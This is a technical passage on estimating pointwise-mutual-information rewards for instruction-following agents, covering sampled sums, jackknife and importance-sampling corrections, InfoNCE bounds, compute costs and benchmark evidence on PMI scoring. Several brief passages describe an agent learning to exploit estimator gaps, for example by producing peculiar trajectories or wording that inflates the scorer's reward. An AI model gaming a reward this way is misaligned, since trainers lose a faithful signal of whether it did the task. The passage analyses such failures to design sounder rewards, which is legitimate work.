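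Extreme values of w can also make the error shrink much more slowly than 1/K. Xu (2026), in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, measured this on the eight-schools model, a standard problem in statistics. Xu wrote the model in two equivalent ways and estimated the log marginal likelihood of each, drawing parameters from a fitted approximation. Exact integration gave −31.311. At K = 2,000, one version's estimate was 0.015 nats too low and the other's was still 0.81 nats too low. Raising K from 1 to 2,000 closed only 56% of the gap between the two estimates, whereas error shrinking as 1/K would have closed nearly all of it. The draws were numerical parameters rather than instructions, but the estimator has the same form, the logarithm of an average.

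A standard correction for the bias is the jackknife, which estimates it from the K scores already computed. Write L_K for the logarithm of the average over all K terms and L_(K−1) for the mean of the K logarithms that result from leaving out one term at a time. The corrected estimate is

K × L_K − (K − 1) × L_(K−1)

According to *Importance Weighted Hierarchical Variational Inference* (2019), the jackknife correction cuts the bias from order 1/K to order 1/K². It needs no further model calls, but *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives* (2018) notes that it increases the variance and that the result is no longer a bound. The correction can also make the estimate much worse when a single term dominates. Suppose only one instruction in a thousand fits the trajectory, and it appears exactly once among the 64 draws. The uncorrected reward is 4.16. Leaving out that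 draw lowers the log-average by about 26 nats, and the jackknife extrapolates from this drop, giving a corrected reward of −20.3. Although the agent followed its instruction exactly, the correction increases the reward's shortfall from 2.7 nats to 27.

### Counting the given instruction or leaving it out

The instruction the agent received probably fits the trajectory, and it is already available during training. Including it in the sum guarantees that p̂(τ) is at least p(τ|g)/K, so the reward can't exceed log K. This ceiling prevents the 30-nat errors, but it makes the reward too low for any trajectory whose PMI is above log K. With K = 64, the ceiling is 4.16 nats, compared with a true value of 6.91.

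Leaving the given instruction out removes the ceiling but brings back the exploit that a separately estimated q(τ) allowed. A peculiar string reserved for one instruction gets a reward of 30 nats if the sampled instructions make it e³⁰ times less likely than the given one does, and 200 nats if they make it e²⁰⁰ times less likely, although the PMI is 6.91 nats in both cases.

A compromise is available when the trainer knows p(g), as with a fixed list of tasks. The given instruction gets its true prior weight instead of 1/K, and the draws from the other instructions share the rest:

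p̂(τ) = p(g) p(τ|g) + (1 − p(g)) × average of p(τ|gᵢ) over draws with gᵢ ≠ g

This estimate is unbiased, and it limits the reward to −log p(g), the PMI's own maximum.

| Denominator | 10 of 100 fit (true PMI 2.30) | 1 of 1,000 fits (true PMI 6.91) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 draws from the prior | 2.37 ± 0.38 | 30 in 94% of attempts, otherwise 4.16 or less |
| Given instruction and 63 draws, equal weights | 2.22 ± 0.33 | 4.16 in 94% of attempts, otherwise 3.47 or less |
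| Given instruction at its prior weight, and 63 draws from the rest | 2.37 ± 0.36 | 6.91 |

The method in the last row is less accurate than the second example suggests, because the given instruction is the only one that fits there. If 10 of 10,000 instructions fit, the true PMI is again 6.91, but 94% of the time the 63 draws miss the other nine. The reward is then log 10,000 = 9.21, which is 2.3 nats too high but still far better than an error of 23 nats.

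Poole and colleagues proved that the two simpler versions bound the mutual information on average. When each trajectory from K instruction-trajectory pairs is scored under all K instructions, the mean reward is a lower bound if the sum includes the matching instruction and an upper bound if it doesn't. The lower bound is known as InfoNCE, a common training objective in representation learning, where a network has to pick an item's true partner out of K candidates. Poole and colleagues also note that log p(τ|g) is an optimal scoring function for InfoNCE, so a trainer who can compute this likelihood doesn't need to learn a scoring function.

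The mutual information lies between the two bounds, but they can be very far apart. If every episode looks like the one-in-a-thousand example, the lower bound is 4.1 nats and the upper bound is 28.4. Poole and colleagues offer an intermediate bound that gives weight α to the sampled average and 1 − α to another estimate of the marginal. This raises the lower bound's maximum to log(K/α), or 7.2 nats for K = 64 and α = 0.05. The intermediate bound needs an extra term computed on mismatched pairs, and its variance grows as α falls.

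No formula can remove the ceiling in general. McAllester and Stratos consider a setting close to the trainer's, where one distribution is fully known and the other is available only through N samples. They show that no lower bound on the KL divergence between them can exceed ln N if it must hold with high confidence for every pair of distributions. The proof replaces 1/N of the sampled distribution with the known one, which makes the divergence at most ln N. At least a quarter of the time, N samples from the altered distribution contain nothing from the replaced part and look exactly like samples from the original. The samples therefore can't rule out the replacement, so the bound can't exceed ln N. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that the sample size must grow exponentially with the mutual information, so certifying 10 nats takes about 22,000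 samples.

The theorem covers methods that assume nothing about the distributions. The weighted version in the table assumes a known prior over a fixed list, which is why it can reach 6.91 with 64 terms.

### Drawing instructions that fit the trajectory

Sampling from the prior spends most of its draws on instructions that have nothing to do with the trajectory. Importance sampling draws them from a different distribution r(g|τ), the proposal, and corrects for the difference with weights:

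p̂(τ) = (1/K) Σ [p(gᵢ) / r(gᵢ|τ)] p(τ|gᵢ)

This estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal gives some probability to every instruction that contributes to the sum. The formulas for bias and variance still apply, but χ² now compares the posterior with the proposal instead of the prior. The best proposal is the posterior itself, because every term then equals p(τ) exactly and one draw is enough. *Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the ideal proposal draws each text with probability proportional to the size of its contribution.

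The posterior over instructions is unknown, but a language model that reads the trajectory can guess the instruction. In *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show a model the sequence of observations and actions from a computer game, ask which instruction the sequence follows, and sample K answers. They do this to attach new instructions to failed episodes, but the same answers could also serve as samples for estimating a normalising term.

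In the one-in-a-thousand example, χ² = 1/r − 1, where r is the proposal's probability for the fitting instruction. The prior has r = 0.001, so χ² = 999. A model that samples the fitting instruction half the time has r = 0.5, so χ² = 1. With eight draws from that model, the bias is 0.06 nats and the standard deviation is 0.35 nats. Sampling from the prior would take about 8,000 draws to reach the same accuracy.

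A proposal that confidently favors the wrong instructions is worse than sampling from the prior. If it gives the instruction that fits the trajectory a probability of one in a million, χ² is about a million. Zhang and colleagues warn that their model sometimes proposes inaccurate or misleading instructions, because it lacks information about the environment or loses track of a long trajectory. The usual protection is to spread the proposal widely, which Domke and Sheldon call defensive sampling. One way to do this is to take 10% of the draws from the prior and compute r for the resulting mixture. No weight can then exceed 10, and the second moment of w is at most ten times its value when sampling from the prior alone.

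Recent work on language models shows both the benefit and the risk of importance sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), estimates of how often a model gives harmful answers were mostly as good with 1,000 importance samples as with 10,000 plain samples. *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (2026) describes the usual failure, in which the proposal covers the target poorly and most samples get negligible weight. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) train their proposal with a loss that penalises gaps in coverage, because they want it to find as many kinds of bad output as possible. A proposal for instructions also needs broad coverage.

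Xu's measurements also suggest that improving the proposal helps more than increasing K. For the harder version of the eight-schools model, 20 draws from a better-fitting approximation gave an estimate within 0.67 nats of the true value, closer than 2,000 draws from the cruder one.

Re and colleagues reduce the variance after sampling. A language model computes probabilities for all possible next tokens as it writes, and their method uses these to average over tokens the model could have written but didn't. For quantities that are sums over tokens, such as entropy, this reduced variance as much as drawing up to 17 times as many samples. For rare-event probabilities estimated by importance sampling, the method had to learn an approximation first, and variance fell by a median of 12%. The likelihood p(τ|g) isn't a sum over the instruction's tokens, so the 12% figure is the better guide here.

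A common variant of importance sampling, used by Zhao and colleagues, divides the weights by their sum. This is convenient when the target distribution is known only up to a constant, but it can misestimate the normalising term unless the proposal covers the prior as well as the posterior. Suppose the proposal picks the fitting instruction 99% of the time. In 53% of attempts, all 64 draws are that instruction. Because the rescaled weights add up to 1, p̂(τ) then equals p(τ|g), and the reward is zero instead of 6.91. Ordinary weights give 6.90 for the same draws.

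### Paraphrases

Computing each weight requires p(g) and r(g|τ) for the exact wording that the proposal produces. If the prior is a log of past requests, a wording such as "get the limescale out of the kettle" probably isn't in it, so its weight is zero even though the log contains "descale the kettle". To avoid this, the trainer can restrict the proposal to instructions in the log, or define the prior as a language model that generates instructions and can score any wording.

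*Large Language Bayes* (2025) has a language model write candidate statistical models for a problem described in words, then weights each by an estimate of how well it explains the data. The candidates come from the same language model that defines the prior, so their prior probabilities cancel and the method needs no weights to correct for how they were sampled. Generating 1,000 candidates took 11 to 14 minutes. As above, the drawback is that candidates written without seeing the data may all fit badly.

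Merging paraphrases in only the prior or only the proposal also distorts the reward. Suppose the task of descaling has a prior of 0.05, split evenly over 50 wordings, and the proposal gives each wording a probability of 0.01. Each wording then has a prior of 0.001, so its correct weight is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. A trainer who groups the wordings when counting past requests, but uses the proposal's probability for the exact string, gets 0.05/0.01 = 5. This makes the estimate of p(τ) 50 times too large and the reward 3.9 nats too low.

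The opposite error occurs when the proposal almost always phrases a task the same way. It then almost never draws the other 49 wordings, which supply 98% of the sum, so the reward is usually 3.9 nats too high. The estimate of the sum is still unbiased in principle, because the very rare draws of other wordings get very large weights. Language models have such habits. Xu collected 360 statistical programs from six models and recorded which of two equivalent forms each program used. The share of one form ranged from 0% to 100% across models and was stable within a model.

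A language model may also give a task more prior probability just because there are many ways to phrase it. Xu treats this as a dispute about whether the prior is good, since the sampler is correct for whatever prior it uses.

If the proposal model reasons before it answers, the probability of an instruction is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. Dividing by the instruction's probability given one particular chain therefore does not give the weight above. A proposal model that answers directly avoids this problem.

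### Averaging over trajectories instead

The instruction side has a mirror image of the sampled sum. The prior is the posterior averaged over what the agent does, so a trainer can draw K trajectories and compute

p̂(g) = (1/K) Σ p(g|τₖ)

The same bias and variance formulas hold, with χ² now taken over trajectories for a fixed instruction. If only one trajectory in a thousand points to g, a sample of 64 will usually miss such trajectories, and the estimated prior will be far too low. But this error does much less harm, because the trainer can compute p̂(g) once and use it for every trajectory in a group, so that the error cancels along with the rest of log p(g). Including each trajectory's own posterior in the average would prevent this cancellation, since the denominators would differ within the group, and each reward would again be capped at log K.

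The K trajectories must be recent and come from instructions drawn from the prior. If the trainer instead uses the group of trajectories sampled for g, and all of them make g likely, the estimated prior of g will be high and the rewards will be near zero. Comparisons within the group remain valid, but any threshold on the reward becomes meaningless.

*Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) sums over both instructions and responses. Its instructions are short lists of principles, called constitutions. For each query, the model writes one response per constitution, and the method scores every response under every constitution. It then normalises this square table of log-probabilities along both rows and columns. Normalising over constitutions gives InfoNCE. Normalising over responses does not estimate PMI, because it uses the same likelihoods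 p(τ|g) rather than posteriors, so a response that is likely under every constitution gets a high ratio. Fränken and colleagues combine the two because they expect a more stable estimate.

### Which errors training removes

When a trainer averages rewards over many episodes, each reward contains the logarithm of another average. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) analyses this arrangement. With N episodes and K draws for each, the mean squared error shrinks like 1/N + 1/K in general, and like 1/N + 1/K² when the function applied to the inner average is smooth enough. If K stays fixed, the average therefore converges to a wrong value as N grows. The paper includes the leave-out reward as an example, under the name expected information gain, and gives the faster rate for it.

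For that rate, the best way to split a large budget is to increase K in proportion to the square root of N. A budget of a million scores would cover about 10,000 episodes with 100 draws each, though Rainforth and colleagues found that the inner average should get a larger share when the budget is smaller. The logarithm is smooth only away from zero, so the rate is not very informative when most samples miss every fitting instruction.

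Training uses each trajectory's reward separately, so errors in individual rewards matter as well as errors in the average. If the trainer draws fresh instructions for each trajectory, the random part of the error has zero mean for every trajectory. It then averages out over many episodes, though it slows learning. This holds exactly only if the update is proportional to the reward, which it no longer is when the trainer divides by the group's standard deviation or sets negative credits to zero.

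The bias χ²/(2K) is larger for trajectories that fit fewer instructions, so it doesn't cancel when trajectories are compared. Suppose trajectory A fits 10 of 100 instructions and trajectory B fits 5 of those 10. Their PMIs are 2.30 and 3.00, and with K = 64 their biases are 0.07 and 0.15. B's true lead of 0.69 nats becomes 0.77 on average. The agent therefore gets slightly too much reward for being specific, and running more episodes doesn't correct this. If the sum includes the given instruction, the effect reverses and B's lead shrinks.

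In this example, the noise is a bigger problem than the bias. With separate draws for A and B, the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.66 nats, nearly as large as the lead. Using the same 64 instructions for both lowers it to 0.40. If the sample contains too many instructions that fit B, those instructions also fit A, so part of the error cancels. It would cancel completely if A and B fitted the same instructions equally well. Trajectories in one group all respond to the same request, so they probably fit many of the same instructions, and sharing the sample adds no computation.

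Sharing a sample of instructions across a group of trajectories doesn't correct the error when none of the sampled instructions fit. Suppose two trajectories fit only the given instruction, and the sampled ones make them e³⁰ and e⁴⁵ times less likely than the given one does. Their rewards then differ by 15 nats, although their PMIs are equal. The trainer should also draw a new sample for each group, because a sample kept for the whole of training leaves out most instructions, and the agent can learn to exploit the gaps.

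### What each method costs

For a trajectory of 20,000 tokens and K = 64 instructions of 20 tokens each, computing the trajectory-side sum requires the model to process the whole trajectory once per instruction, or 64 × 20,000 = 1.28 million tokens. The model can't reuse its work on the trajectory when the instruction changes, because the instruction comes first and the model's internal representation of a text depends on everything before it. The count includes the tool replies, which the model has to read but not score.

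To estimate the instruction prior, the trajectory goes before the instruction, so the model can read it once, cache the result and score 64 instructions against it. This takes 20,000 + 64 × 20 = 21,280 tokens, about one sixtieth as many as rereading the trajectory for each instruction. Doing this for every trajectory in a batch of 64, each with a different instruction, gives the posterior of every instruction given every trajectory. Averaging these posteriors over trajectories gives p̂(g) for each instruction in the batch.

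| Normalising term | Tokens processed for it |
|---|---|
| p(g) from an unconditional score or a content-free context | 20 and a short context, once per instruction |
| p(g) averaged over 64 trajectories | 1,280 per trajectory, beyond the 20,000 already read for the posterior |
| p(τ) from an unconditional score or a content-free context | about 20,000 per trajectory |
| p(τ) averaged over 64 instructions from the prior | 1.28 million per trajectory |
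| p(τ) averaged over 8 instructions from a proposal | about 180,000 per trajectory |

The last row includes 20,000 tokens for the model that reads the trajectory and proposes instructions.

Comparing token counts makes scoring look slower relative to acting than it is. An agent generates its tokens one after another, while a model can score a finished text in parallel, so 64 scorings take much less than 64 times as long as generating the trajectory. For the cached version, token counts also leave out the compute each instruction token needs to attend to all 20,000 stored positions, and the memory needed to hold the cache until the last instruction is done.

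The trajectory-side sum can also drop an instruction early, once its posterior weight, tracked token by token, becomes negligible. If four of the 64 instructions still have non-negligible weight after 2,000 tokens, finishing only those brings the total to 64 × 2,000 + 4 × 18,000 = 200,000 tokens. This is safe only if none of the dropped instructions would have regained weight later, as one might if its distinctive step comes at the end of the task.

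## Unconditional scores and content-free contexts, tested on fixed models

Unconditional scores and content-free contexts take much less compute than sampled sums. Most of the evidence on the first two methods comes from multiple-choice questions given to language models with fixed weights.

### An answer option in place of an instruction

In these tests the question x takes the place of the trajectory, and each answer option y takes the place of an instruction. For every option, the tester computes

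score(y) = log p(y|x) − log p(y|u)

and picks the option with the highest score. This is the instruction-side reward, with log p(y|u) as the estimate of the log-prior. The text u can be a start token alone, a short task phrase such as "Answer:", or the full prompt with a neutral filler such as "N/A" where the question would be.

When testers use several fillers, the reward depends on how they average the results. Suppose an instruction has a probability of 0.20 after one filler and 0.02 after another. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.11. Averaging the log-probabilities is equivalent to using a probability of 0.063, and averaging the correction factors 1/0.20 and 1/0.02 is equivalent to using 0.036. The reward for the same trajectory can therefore differ by 1.1 nats. If the fillers were real trajectories, averaging the probabilities would be correct, because p(g) is defined as that average.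 For made-up fillers, no such argument favours any of the three methods.

A test ranks several options against one question, so errors in the options' priors change the result. In group-based training, the corresponding instruction prior cancels, so the tests are most relevant to uses where it doesn't, such as filtering trajectories across instructions. They are weaker evidence about scoring trajectories without their context, since a trajectory may be 20,000 tokens long.

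### Surface form competition

The probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, so different wordings of the same answer have to share its probability. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. In one of their examples, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model may assign a high probability to some kind of bath, but most of that probability goes to "bathtub", which isn't an option, so "whirlpool bath" can get a lower probability than "puddle".

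Dividing by the prior can correct this. Suppose the model gives the idea of a bath a probability of 0.6 after the question and 0.003 without it, and words that idea as "whirlpool bath" 1% of the time either way. The probability of "whirlpool bath" is then 0.006 after the question and 0.00003 without it, a ratio of 200. The 1% cancels because it is a factor in both probabilities. If "puddle" has probabilities of 0.02 and 0.001, its ratio is 20, so "whirlpool bath" has the higher PMI even though "puddle" has the higher raw probability after the question.

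The probability of the wording cancels only if the choice of wording doesn't depend on the question. For an agent that writes text, that choice probably depends on the trajectory. Suppose a scorer words a task as "descale the kettle" 2% of the time, but 90% of the time once the agent has written that phrase in its notes. The agent's reward rises by log 45 = 3.8 nats, with no change in what it does to the kettle.

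Unconditional scores from GPT-2 and GPT-3 were too erratic to use, so Holtzman and colleagues instead score each option after a short phrase from the task, usually the end of the prompt. The phrase is "because" for "The bar closed because" and "the answer is:" for most question-answering tasks. They call the resulting score domain-conditional PMI. In the bar example, GPT-3 gives "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3 AM", but mentioning the bar raises the probability of the second option more, so it has the higher PMI.

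Holtzman and colleagues tested their explanation by reversing the items in COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. The model scored one fixed sentence after each of the two options, so the options no longer competed as texts. The results only partly support their conclusion that surface form competition is the main reason raw probability does worse than PMI. Raw probability did better on the reversed items for four of the eight model sizes, the same for one, and worse for three, including the largest.

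The experiment also compares the two forms of PMI, because scoring the fixed sentence corresponds to the trajectory side. In theory, both forms should pick the same answers. With the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, PMI was right on 89.2% of the original items and 83.6% of the reversed ones. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the reversed sentences are less natural, and that "so" and "because" are not exact opposites.

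Kumar, Park and Tsvetkov (2023), in *GEN-Z*, found a difference in the other direction. They classified short texts with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, using one description per label ("This is terrible", for instance). One method scored each label by the probability of the text given the description. The other used the probability of the description given the text, divided by the description's probability after a start token. The first method did better on 15 of the 17 data sets in their main comparison. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, it scored 87.1 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights all labels equally, and the second scored 75.7. A trainer therefore can't assume that a result for one side of the reward holds for the other.

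Dividing by the description's probability given only the start token still gave better results than using its raw probability on all 17 data sets, with the SST-2 result rising from 65.9 to 75.7. This may be because the descriptions of different labels share most of their words, so much of the error in the unconditional score is the same for every label. Instructions written to a common template might benefit in the same way.

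### Where the correction helps and where it hurts

Holtzman and colleagues tested every size of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on 16 sets of questions. For the largest GPT-3, PMI was best or tied for best on 62.5% of the sets. The table gives six of its results, as percentages of correct answers. "Prior alone" means picking the option most probable after the task phrase, without the question.

| Test | Guessing | Prior alone | Raw probability | Log-probability per token | PMI |
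|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 22.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| COPA | 50 | 56.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

These results are for a model from 2020, and current models score far higher on most of these tests, but the pattern is still useful. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the prior alone does much worse than guessing because the right answers tend to be unusual phrases. Subtracting this misleading prior raises the score by 24.8 points over raw probability. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the ending of a short passage, the prior alone does much better than guessing, so subtracting it discards useful evidence. ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, shows the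 same loss. COPA is an exception because PMI helps even though the prior alone is slightly better than guessing.

Holtzman and colleagues attribute the HellaSwag result to its wrong endings, which GPT-2 wrote. Many are on topic but strange in themselves, so a reader can reject them without looking at the passage. In ARC-Easy, they found many stock phrases among the correct answers, and these phrases also have high priors.

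But lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a worse estimate of PMI. Dividing out a prior that carries information about the right answer lowers accuracy even when the PMI is exact, as it would in guessing the kitchen robot's instruction. A reward isn't used to guess the instruction, so the loss of accuracy on HellaSwag isn't a reason to avoid PMI on the instruction side. The loss is more worrying on the trajectory side, where a strange ending corresponds to strange behaviour.

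Averaging the log-probability over tokens is a rough correction for the prior too. Holtzman and colleagues note that language models' vocabularies consist of word pieces with roughly similar frequencies, so the number of tokens in a text is related to its log-probability. Averaging divides by this number instead of subtracting a prior, so it requires no extra scoring. But it applies the same correction to rare and common instructions of the same length.

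### Later replications and current practice

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) sets out a standard for evaluating language models. It compares four ways of scoring answer options on 15 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, all of them base models that have not been trained to follow instructions. The scores are raw log-probability, log-probability per token, log-probability per character, and PMI with "Answer:" as the neutral context. PMI was best for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, 10 on ARC-Challenge, 8 on CommonsenseQA, and none on ARC-Easy or HellaSwag. These results match the earlier pattern, and most of the models came out after that pattern was reported.

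The standard prescribes PMI for those three tests because their answers tend to contain unexpected words. PMI also gave the best results for 8 of 15 models on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, but Gu and colleagues chose the score per character there because it takes less computation. For yes-or-no questions they use raw probability, arguing that a model should be able to produce such common words without a correction. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) still uses PMI with "Answer:" to evaluate base models on the same three tests.

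For stronger models, the problem largely disappears when the prompt lists the options with letters and the model answers with a single letter, which has no competing wordings. On ARC-Challenge, this raised the score of Llama 3 70B, the largest model in the comparison, from 69.0% with PMI to 93.7%. For an agent with a short, fixed list of instructions, a trainer could likewise show the scorer the whole list and ask which instruction fits the trajectory. That would give probabilities over a contrast set, although a preference for certain letters could still distort them.

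Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, tested six models with and without the answer options listed in the prompt. Without the list, PMI always improved accuracy. PMI generally lowered accuracy for the two strongest models, which were instruction-tuned, and they also did worst without the list. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend PMI without listed options for base models, and listed options without PMI for instruction-tuned ones.

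They also worked out when surface form competition can change a prediction. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other texts. Even if all of those texts were other ways to say "puddle", that option would reach only 0.45, so the prediction can't change. When the prompt listed the options and included two worked examples, surface form competition could have changed at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' predictions on any of the three tests. A scorer that sees the candidate instructions in its prompt should therefore need little correction for wording, but its preference for one instruction over another may still need correcting.

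### Choosing the filler

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) introduced contextual calibration, a related method for tasks with a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" and "negative". The method replaces the real input with content-free fillers and finds the adjustment that makes every label equally likely after them. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.8 after a filler and 0.7 after a real review. Dividing each label's probability after the review by its probability after the filler gives 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 for "positive" and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for "negative", so the corrected prediction is "negative". In this simple form, calibration with one filler ranks the labels exactly as PMI does with that filler as u.

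Holtzman and colleagues describe the method as targeting three biases. When the prompt contains worked examples, a model may favour the label that appears most often in them or the one that appears last. It may also favour common words in any prompt. The examples cause the first two biases, so a filler can measure them only if it follows the same examples in the same prompt, which a start token by itself does not. For an agent, the equivalent is to keep the system prompt and the log format and replace only the events in the log.

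Holtzman and colleagues compared domain-conditional PMI with the published results for contextual calibration on five tests. With the largest GPT-3, PMI scored higher on four, by 0.8 to 6.5 points. Contextual calibration scored higher on SST-2, with 75.8% against 71.4%. The two sets of results come from different papers, so the filler is not the only difference between them.

The choice of phrase may also explain some of the disagreement about whether PMI works. Brown, Mann and colleagues used "Answer:" or "A:" for every task in *Language Models Are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper. According to Wiegreffe and colleagues, this improved accuracy on only 5 of 17 data sets. Holtzman and colleagues wrote a phrase for each task and found gains on most of their tests. The tasks and baselines also differ, so the phrase can't explain all of the disagreement.

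Accuracy varies with the wording of the whole prompt, even with PMI. Holtzman and colleagues tried 15 templates on SST-2. For the 1.6-billion-parameter GPT-2, PMI raised the mean accuracy across templates from 57.3% to 69.8%, but it also raised the standard deviation from 8.2 to 13.3 points. For the largest GPT-3, PMI raised the mean from 72.5% to 74.8%, and the standard deviation with PMI was about 14 points.

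A neutral context that resembles the real prompt more closely isn't necessarily better. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried including the list of options in the denominator whenever it was in the numerator. This should isolate the effect of the question, which is then the only difference between the two contexts, but it did worse than a denominator without the list. When a model sees the options without a question, its probabilities may reflect guesses about which one looks like an answer, and dividing by them removes information that helps accuracy. As with HellaSwag, this result doesn't show which denominator gives the better PMI.

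Averaging over real inputs avoids having to choose a filler. In *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022) gave a model 500 questions from a data set, rescaled the probabilities of the possible answers to sum to 1 for each question, and averaged them across questions. Each answer's average is its prior under that model and data set. This is the instruction-side sampled sum with questions in place of trajectories, and it is consistent with the posteriors by construction.

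To choose between prompts, they wrote 20 templates for each of eight data sets, estimated the mutual information between questions and answers under each template, and picked the template with the highest value. With the largest GPT-3, the chosen templates' accuracy was on average 90% of the way from the mean to the best, and on three data sets the chosen template was the best one. The method was less reliable with smaller models, and it failed on two tests where hardly any template beat guessing.

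This is good evidence that high mutual information tends to go with correct answers in prompts that people wrote in good faith. But mutual information stays the same if a model swaps "positive" and "negative" every time. None of the 20 templates was found by searching for high mutual information, whereas an agent's behaviour would be.

### Subtracting only part of the prior

When the prior is poorly estimated, a trainer can subtract only a fraction β of it, like the factor λ in the earlier work on chatbot replies:

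score = log p(g|τ) − β log p(g) = PMI(g; τ) + (1 − β) log p(g)

A β below 1 keeps some preference for common instructions. In the kitchen example, descaling the kettle ranks above washing the dishes once β exceeds 0.14.

*Diverse Retrieval-Augmented In-Context Learning for Dialogue State Tracking* (King and Flanigan, 2023) uses this score to track what a customer has asked a booking system for. The language model writes several candidate updates, such as a restaurant search in the same area as the hotel. The method then ranks up to five of them by their probability given the conversation, divided by their prior raised to the power β. To get the prior, King and Flanigan put each update before its conversation in the prompt's worked examples, so the model has to predict an update before it has seen the new conversation. This keeps the format and the examples without needing a filler.

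They set β to 0.4, after tuning by hand on 100 dialogues, and report that values between 0 and 1 worked better than a full subtraction. A simple model shows why this might be. Suppose the estimated log-prior equals the true one plus an independent error. The estimate then varies too much from one text to another, and shrinking it reduces the error. The best factor is

β = V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true log-priors and E is the variance of the errors. A β of 0.4 is the best choice when E is one and a half times V, so the error in the estimate would be larger than the differences it is meant to measure. King and Flanigan chose β for accuracy rather than for a good estimate of PMI, so their value is only loosely comparable.

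They also set a floor on the prior, at 10⁻⁷ with several worked examples and 10⁻⁵ with one formatting example. If a customer names a restaurant that appears in none of the examples, its estimated prior can be so low that dividing by it dominates the score. A floor of 10⁻⁷ limits the correction to 16.1 nats, or 6.4 after multiplying by 0.4.

The gains measured on 200 dialogues were small. The share of turns in which every detail was right rose from 56.1% to 57.9% with examples from 5% of the training data, and from 46.0% to 46.7% with only the formatting example. The baseline took the most likely token at each step, so some of the gain may come from generating several candidates rather than from the prior.

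For a reward on the instruction side, β makes no difference within a group. On the trajectory side, the extra term (1 − β) log p(τ) rewards common behaviour. This protects against strange trajectories but also gives some reward to behaviour that ignores the instruction. In the kitchen example, filling the kettle scores higher than stopping at the counter for any β above 0.11, so even partial subtraction is enough there.

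### Blank and noisy images

When the scorer is a vision-language model, the input missing from the prior is an image or a video. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin et al., 2023) estimates the prior of a text from either sampled images or images of random noise. Sampled images give a Monte Carlo estimate of the sum over images. Noise images are a content-free context and need no data, but the model may respond to them oddly.

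For example, a model trained on captioned photographs might associate grey noise with fog or a broken screen. The estimated prior for "Wipe the steam off the mirror" would then be too high, and every trajectory with that instruction would get too low a reward.

For a robot, a trainer could instead repeat the first frame of the episode for the length of the video. This is closer to p(g|s₁), the prior given the starting state. But a still video also shows a robot doing nothing, so it might make "wait here" too probable and "clear the table" too improbable. Averaging over real episodes that begin in the same state avoids this, if the trainer has enough of them.

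### Accuracy and the size of the reward

A scorer that can't pick the right instruction out of four is unlikely to make a good reward, so low accuracy is a useful warning. High accuracy is much weaker evidence, because it depends only on how the scorer ranks the options within each question. An error that leaves this ranking unchanged can still differ from one trajectory to the next.

Such errors can be large when the scorer works with free text. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured the total probability that models give to the answer options. On MMLU, showing the options without the question raised this total from 0% to 67% on average and changed accuracy by about 6 points. Adding the question raised the total by only 3 more points but raised accuracy by 12. In some models, the total rose substantially across prompt formats while accuracy stayed the same.

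For an agent, this means that two trajectories can produce the same ranking of instructions but receive very different rewards. Suppose one trajectory ends in the middle of a tool reply, and the scorer gives all the listed instructions together a probability of 0.001. Another ends with the words "The task was:", and the total is 0.9. If the relative probabilities of the instructions are the same in both cases, the second trajectory's reward is log 900 = 6.8 nats higher for every instruction, yet both trajectories would score the same on an accuracy test. Dividing each instruction's probability by the total for the list, as Sorensen and colleagues do with answers, removes this difference. Placing a fixed prompt between the trajectory and the instruction also helps, but the agent may still influence what the scorer predicts next.

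Accuracy tests also use questions that someone wrote beforehand, whereas an agent produces its own trajectories and learns to repeat the ones that score well. Suppose one trajectory in 10,000 receives a large reward by mistake. A test with 500 independent cases has a 95% chance of containing none. A training run with 64 trajectories for each of 10,000 instructions would produce about 64 of them even if the policy never changed, and rewarding them would make the policy more likely to produce others.

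## Experiments in which the true value is known

Checking whether a score is right in nats requires data whose true PMI, or at least mutual information, can be calculated. Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure this. Researchers have used random numbers from distributions with a known formula, and questions that so many people have answered that the answer counts give the probabilities directly.

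### Correlated random numbers

Poole and colleagues drew pairs of vectors x and y with 20 coordinates each. Each coordinate of x follows a normal distribution and has correlation ρ with the matching coordinate of y. The mutual information is then

I(x; y) = −(20/2) log(1 − ρ²)

so ρ = 0.43 gives 2 nats and ρ = 0.80 gives 10. A neural network learns to score how well an x and a y belong together, and an estimator turns the scores into a value in nats. In a harder version, a random matrix multiplies y and each coordinate is then cubed. Both steps are reversible, so the mutual information stays the same.

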